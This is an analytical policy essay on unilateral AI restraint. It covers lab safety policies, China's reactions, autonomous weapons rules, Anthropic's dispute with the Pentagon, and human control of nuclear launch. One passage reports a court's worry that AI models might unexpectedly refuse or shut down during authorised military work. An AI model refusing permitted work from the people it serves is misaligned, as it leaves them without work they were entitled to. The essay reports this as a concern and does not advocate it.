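The leading labs' safety policies already mention rivals' conduct, but mostly as a condition under which a company may do less. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

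In the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that unconditional promise in the February 2026 revision, which separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the revision, a delay in development depends on Anthropic believing both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The policy therefore incorporates the race objection, since Anthropic has no duty to wait if it believes it is behind.

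*Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (The Irish Times, June 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted developers to create a way to slow down or pause if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage. The company warned that unilateral slowdowns could backfire if less cautious developers carried on. Five months later, it adopted its 14-day wait and delayed its next model without waiting for anyone else, so it now does more alone than one would expect from its policy.

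Conditions like OpenAI's are a poor template for a law. They let the least careful developer influence everyone's standards, and if several companies have them, one reckless release could loosen the rules at all of them. OpenAI's condition also depends on a release, which competitors can see, but a lab cannot reliably know what safeguards a rival applies to a model it uses only internally.

### What Chinese officials and experts say

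Within days of Amodei's September essay, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called it "fearmongering" and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War script". *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026), found that very little of the criticism concerned pacing. Most of it concerned how Amodei and other Americans talk about China.

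The essay said that America could slow down only as far as its lead over authoritarian regimes allowed, and it called for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. Global Times and China Daily read this as a plan to hold Chinese companies back and then write the world's safety rules without them. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that when someone combines a policy proposal with an attack on the Communist Party, the party will always answer the attack. Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 lab employees had called for a slowdown earlier, in June and July, and their calls got some press coverage in China but no official reply.

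State media also quote experts, but the quotes are a doubtful guide to expert opinion because editors choose whom to quote. The experts in Qi's Global Times article said that Amodei and his Republican critics both want to contain China. They also called for more coordination between the major economies, so even this article did not rule out talks.

Sheehan and Zhuang found more variety outside the official outlets. Much of the coverage in China's business and technology press only reported who in America supported pacing and who didn't. Many people in technology and policy circles were sceptical, some because they distrusted the motives of those calling for a slowdown and others because they doubted it could work. Americans have raised both doubts too. In private, some influential members of China's AI policy community said they were increasingly worried about the risks of frontier models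 and interested in pacing as one response. Sheehan and Zhuang add that the wider community is in no way embracing it.

The Townhall column shows how deep the distrust is. Its author told a counterpart in Beijing that America and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

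These reactions fit badly with NIPP's theory. If Beijing had wanted a treaty in order to cheat on it, it could have pursued the opening it had in September, but it responded with insults. The reactions fit Salib's theory better, since Chinese writers complained most insistently about being held back. They also suggest that Beijing would be more receptive to an American proposal for pacing if it came without a list of measures against China, although many of the proposal's supporters in Washington would then abandon it.

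Beijing could also change its mind without any American proposal. Singer thinks the foreign ministry's reaction reflects the current state of relations, and that China's position may well shift as its companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Amodei now considers something like this the most realistic route to a global slowdown. He expects democracies to restrain China through security and export controls, and China to limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party. r would then rise without a treaty, but Congress can't know when, so an American rule that took effect next year might be in force for some time with no Chinese counterpart.

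## Military use: what a country loses by restraining itself alone

China would probably not match an American limit on military AI, and the US couldn't use access to its market to change that, because countries don't buy weapons from their rivals. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act gives two reasons for the Act's military exemption: the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and war already has its own body of international law.

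The law of war formally binds both sides. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians whatever weapon they use. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, points out in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that America's legal obligations require human responsibility for the use of force even when the weapon is a bow and arrow. But a commander can be responsible for an attack without having approved each target. Premise 2 of the race objection, that the rival is not bound by the rule, is true of any rule stricter than existing law.

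### Speed and secrecy

A lab that loses a few weeks to a safety rule can often make them up, but in combat a faster system can destroy a slower one before its owner can learn from the delay. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves America 90 seconds to respond, according to SecurityWeek. If an operator needed 15 seconds to approve each interception, they could approve only six in that time, and at least 14 missiles would get through if China fired 20.

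Hegseth applies the same reasoning to the adoption of new weapons. In a January 2026 memo quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, he called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and concluded that "speed wins". But how quickly an army adopts a weapon is separate from how quickly the weapon reacts. Requiring a human decision before each attack slows the weapon in battle, while requiring six months of testing delays its arrival but may leave it just as fast in service.

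Secrecy makes the objection stronger still. A drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that attacks by itself can be the same machine with a different software setting. An inspector who counted every drone in a Chinese warehouse would learn nothing about that setting, whereas a satellite can see the buildings and power lines that large training runs need. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* describes the resulting worry that a less conscientious enemy will exploit any limit a country puts on its own forces.

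Losing a war to China would also be much worse than falling behind in commercial AI, so premise 4, that leading matters more than the risk, is easier to defend here than in commerce. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much fighting power a country would give up by adopting a given rule.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. America doesn't ban such weapons. Its main policy on them is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The updated version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise that judgment by choosing where and when to release a weapon, without approving each target.

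The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires three senior officials to approve most new systems before formal development and again before they enter service. It exempts several kinds of weapon from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive doesn't cover autonomous cyber capabilities, even though a cyberattack can happen faster than any drone strike.

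These rules may already be looser. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

A rule that required a human decision before every attack would go much further than the 2023 text. Its main drawback might be vulnerability to jamming, rather than the time operators take to decide. Drones usually receive approval by radio, and the enemy can jam the signal. A drone that can finish its attack alone still works when the signal is jammed.

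A model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War gives a rough idea of the price. When both sides can see and aim at each other, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit, e, multiplied by the square of the number of units, N:

strength = e × N²

If waiting for approval halves the rate at which drones can attack, the restrained side needs about 1.4 times as many drones (the square root of 2) to be as strong as before. If jamming means that only one attack in five gets approval in time, it needs about 2.2 times as many. If the enemy cuts the link completely, no number of drones is enough. The model ignores surprise, terrain and much else, but it shows that the disadvantage created by the rule depends heavily on whether operators can stay in contact with their weapons.

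America can't count on making up the difference with more drones, since China makes most of the world's small commercial ones. The Pentagon is trying to build more, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new command to unite the military's scattered drone programmes and begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to build cheap unmanned systems in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the drones cost America. The command needs authorisation from Congress, which could attach conditions on human control. But the officials in charge have written that Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if no legislation comes.

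A human decision can prevent many weapons from making the same mistake at once. Soldiers who misread a situation tend to do so in different ways, and some hold their fire, whereas a thousand drones with the same software may all mistake the same kind of vehicle for a missile launcher. If this happened during a stand-off near Taiwan, the two sides could be at war before anyone had decided to start one.

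A narrower ban would keep much of this protection while restricting the military less. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users can't predict, and regulating the rest. An interceptor aimed at missiles could remain legal under such a rule, so Michael's 90-second example is no argument against it. The army would still lose some capability, because a jammed drone couldn't keep hunting infantry on its own.

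### What other countries will accept

About 100 countries want legally binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). A week of UN talks in Geneva ended on 21 November without producing them. Russia, Israel and the United States opposed binding rules, and the talks ran under a convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but left open whether it would be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat.

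Some observers want willing countries to negotiate a treaty outside that convention. Brazil and New Zealand, two of seven countries that proposed formal negotiations, would lose little by signing one, but a country on Russia's border would give up weapons that its most likely attacker keeps. Such a treaty could still make autonomous attacks on people less acceptable, but America would still lack reciprocal limits from China or Russia.

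CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* calls China's position strategically ambiguous. Beijing has expressed on-and-off support for some kind of ban while the People's Liberation Army tries to automate nearly everything it does. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, China defined the weapons it was concerned about by five features, including no human control during the whole task and no way to stop the weapon once it has started. A drone with an off switch falls outside that definition, so China could support a ban on the weapons it defined and give up almost nothing.

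Chinese officials have also said that weapons must remain under human control, and the Communist Party has its own reason to want this because it insists on absolute command of the army. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a review of dozens of Chinese journal articles, found that many Chinese defence experts doubted whether the army had the data, testing methods or trustworthy systems it would need for military AI. American planners can't predict from this what Chinese drones would do in a war, but Chinese commanders probably don't want weapons they can't control, and they may keep humans involved for their own reasons.

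Neither America nor China has been willing to commit even to general principles. At a 2026 summit in A Coruña, 35 of 85 countries signed a nonbinding statement on human control, clear command and risk assessment, but both declined, according to BTW Media.

### Anthropic's refusal

Early in 2026, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, over limits of this kind. Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, and the military used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. But the company ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026) explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department). He considered such surveillance incompatible with democratic values.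 Fully autonomous weapons might one day "prove critical" to national defence, but he thought current models were too unreliable to run them. He had offered to help improve their reliability, and the Pentagon had not accepted.

The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" and threatened to drop Anthropic, label it a supply chain risk and use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the limits. Amodei refused. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought the Pentagon's last contract wording made "virtually no progress" on either use.

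The Pentagon had practical reasons as well as political ones. A senior official complained that Anthropic's limits left a large grey area and that the military couldn't negotiate every use with a supplier, according to an Axios report cited by Scientific American. Peter Asaro, who campaigns for robot arms control, thought the official might have a point about surveillance, which is hard to define, but suspected that the Pentagon wanted the forbidden uses and didn't want to say so. Michael argued that the planned Golden Dome missile shield needs automation because nobody can station human operators in orbit to aim its interceptors. But he told Pirate Wires that Anthropic had been open to that use, so missile defence can't fully explain the dispute.

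The courts have split over the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic. In August, a federal judge in California found that one was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products did not meaningfully threaten national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). It also found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

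The limits themselves had hardly hindered the military before the dispute. Amodei wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two exclusions had not held up the military's use of its models. The Pentagon lost Claude for intelligence analysis and planning, which Anthropic was happy to support, because it chose to ban the company. Anthropic's refusal also did not reduce what America could build, since the Pentagon can buy from other suppliers. CIGI notes that the dispute has boosted defence start-ups that want to put AI directly into weapons.

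The Pentagon's worry about depending on a supplier is still reasonable. An army shouldn't have to discover in battle which uses a private company forbids. A law would avoid this problem because it would bind every supplier equally, and commanders would know its terms before planning an operation. Its limits might be the ones Anthropic wanted or different ones.

### Testing and human review

Anthropic argued against fully autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability, which testing measures. The 2023 directive requires realistic tests against enemies who adapt and try countermeasures. It also requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request instructions. Hegseth, who has little patience with the bureaucracy around testing, put "test and evaluation" on a list of barriers that the department now treats as operational risks, and said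 "we are blowing up these barriers" (Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

Testing delays a weapon's entry into service. If a test delays a new drone by six months and the chance of war with China is 2% a year, there is roughly a 1% chance that war starts during the delay, while the army still relies on the older drone. That risk is small, and most tests should be worth it if they find serious faults with any regularity.

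The case for restraint is weaker once a war has begun. Both armies may then change their drones' software every few weeks to get around the other side's jamming, so an update that had to pass a three-month test would be obsolete before it arrived. The directive reduces this problem by requiring a new senior review only when a change takes the weapon outside what the officials approved. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Michael wants different rules for different levels of risk and expects to revise them more often than in the past. A drone that looks for mines in the Strait of Hormuz doesn't need the same scrutiny as one that looks for people, so one can accept Michael's approach without accepting Hegseth's view of testing.

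Weak testing can also kill a country's own troops. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot worked largely automatically, and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. That design made sense against a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were flying. An interceptor in orbit would have fewer friendly aircraft to confuse with missiles, as Michael suggests, but the Patriot shows that a system designed for one kind of battle can fail in another.

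Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth in June to ask how he would manage the risks of autonomous weapons if the revised directive sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' judgment (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). His questions covered friendly fire and harm to civilians in countries that host American forces. He also asked whether an enemy might deliberately cause an accident with an autonomous weapon so that allies would close their bases to the United States. Losing a base in Japan could hurt America more in a war with China than getting a drone a few months late.

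The war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, two days after Amodei's statement. During the war, an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing American officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

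Until it does, nobody outside can say whether the school would have survived if the military had used less AI. If the fault was an outdated database entry, a human planner relying on it could have made the same mistake. The case does show that a human decision at the end of the process gives little protection if the person has no current information or no time, and a thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds.

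Careful review at that pace needs more people, but it needn't slow the campaign much. If one analyst spent half an hour on each target, checking recent images and looking for schools and hospitals, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. About 63 analysts working in three shifts could do that in a day. The staffing would become a serious burden only with a second or third analyst per target, and even then its cost would be tiny compared with the war's. Many targets in an air campaign are buildings, which can't move, so their review can start before the war does. Review is much harder for a missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes.

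A Senate committee has approved a bill that would define the directive's vague phrase about human judgment. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and stop it. The weapon would also need a fail-safe for manual control and would have to record how it selected its targets. Keeping records barely hinders a weapon in battle, since it can store them on board. Allowing intervention could hinder it more where the enemy jams the radio, unless the bill's final wording lets a commander set limits of time and area in advance.

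### Who decides to launch nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification. But America would lose little by maintaining human control even if China did not.

A country that alone promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launches would lose a few minutes in responding to an attack. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between America and China, and one from a submarine close to the coast takes less. An automatic system could fire back before the incoming warheads destroyed the missile silos or killed the president. Two American defence writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in 2019 that shrinking warning times might require such a system. But America always has missile submarines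 at sea, which could still retaliate hours or days after an attack on its silos. Automating its own launches would not help an enemy destroy those submarines. Xi made the promise even though China, which has fewer submarines and a smaller arsenal, probably gives up more by it than America does.

Human control can prevent a false alarm from starting a war. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that America had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve many more, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. A system that launched automatically on the same data could have killed hundreds of millions of people.

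Under the inequality that weighs a catastrophe against a lost lead, even a one-sided rule requiring human control of nuclear launch easily passes, because it removes a very large harm and hardly raises the chance that a rival wins. Governments nevertheless disagree about putting human control in a UN text. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that in late 2025 a General Assembly committee approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and that America and Russia voted against it. Voting against the resolution doesn't imply support for automatic launch. American policy, for example, has been to keep a human involved in every step critical to a president's decision.

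The Lima statement leaves a gap, because a human can make the decision and still depend on AI for all the information behind it. If AI interprets the radar and satellite data and recommends a response with five minutes left, the president may have no practical way to disagree. A separate warning channel that doesn't use the same software would reduce this danger. It would cost money, but it wouldn't slow the response if the two channels ran side by side.

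### What America lost in 1969 and 1991

America has twice unilaterally given up weapons while the Soviet Union was free to keep its own. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. American laboratories kept working on vaccines and other defences, and by 1973 the army had destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the treaty that banned these weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its true scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

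The Soviet Union cheated, as the race objection predicted, but gained very little by it. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the army that spreads them. America also still had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and the Soviet Union never used its stockpile against America. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. America's restraint had removed the danger of such an accident only at its own plants.

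The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, but its example did not persuade Soviet officials to do the same. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were secretly continuing theirs. China might likewise doubt an American promise about AI software it can't inspect.

Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons is a good guide to limits on AI in nuclear launch, where America would give up something of little use and keep a strong deterrent. It doesn't apply well to drones, because armies use them every day and a threat of nuclear retaliation isn't a believable answer to an enemy whose drones react faster. The result might have been very different if Nixon had given up tanks and the Soviet Union had kept them.

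In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He didn't wait for a treaty. Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps, and the two countries withdrew thousands of weapons. Neither side got inspections, and the United States has since accused Russia of not keeping all its promises. Russia is thought to have between one and two thousand tactical warheads today.

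America again lost little. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved that summer, so many of the short-range weapons in Europe no longer had a plausible target. Moscow had its own reasons to follow. After the failed coup in August, both governments feared that somebody might steal or seize control of Soviet warheads, and Gorbachev's government could hardly afford to guard them all. China is in no such crisis today, and it would be more likely to match an American step on autonomous weapons if its leaders came to fear losing control of their own.

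Bush also had some of the naval warheads stored so that they would be available in a future crisis. Restraint on autonomous weapons could work similarly. The Pentagon could develop and test a mode in which drones attack without approval, train some units to use it, and forbid its use unless an enemy used such weapons first. America would give up some surprise and practice, and perhaps lose the first engagement, but it would still have the weapon. A ban on development would leave it years behind if China cheated. China could adopt the same policy, but American planners could not know whether Chinese drones would attack without approval on the first day of a war.
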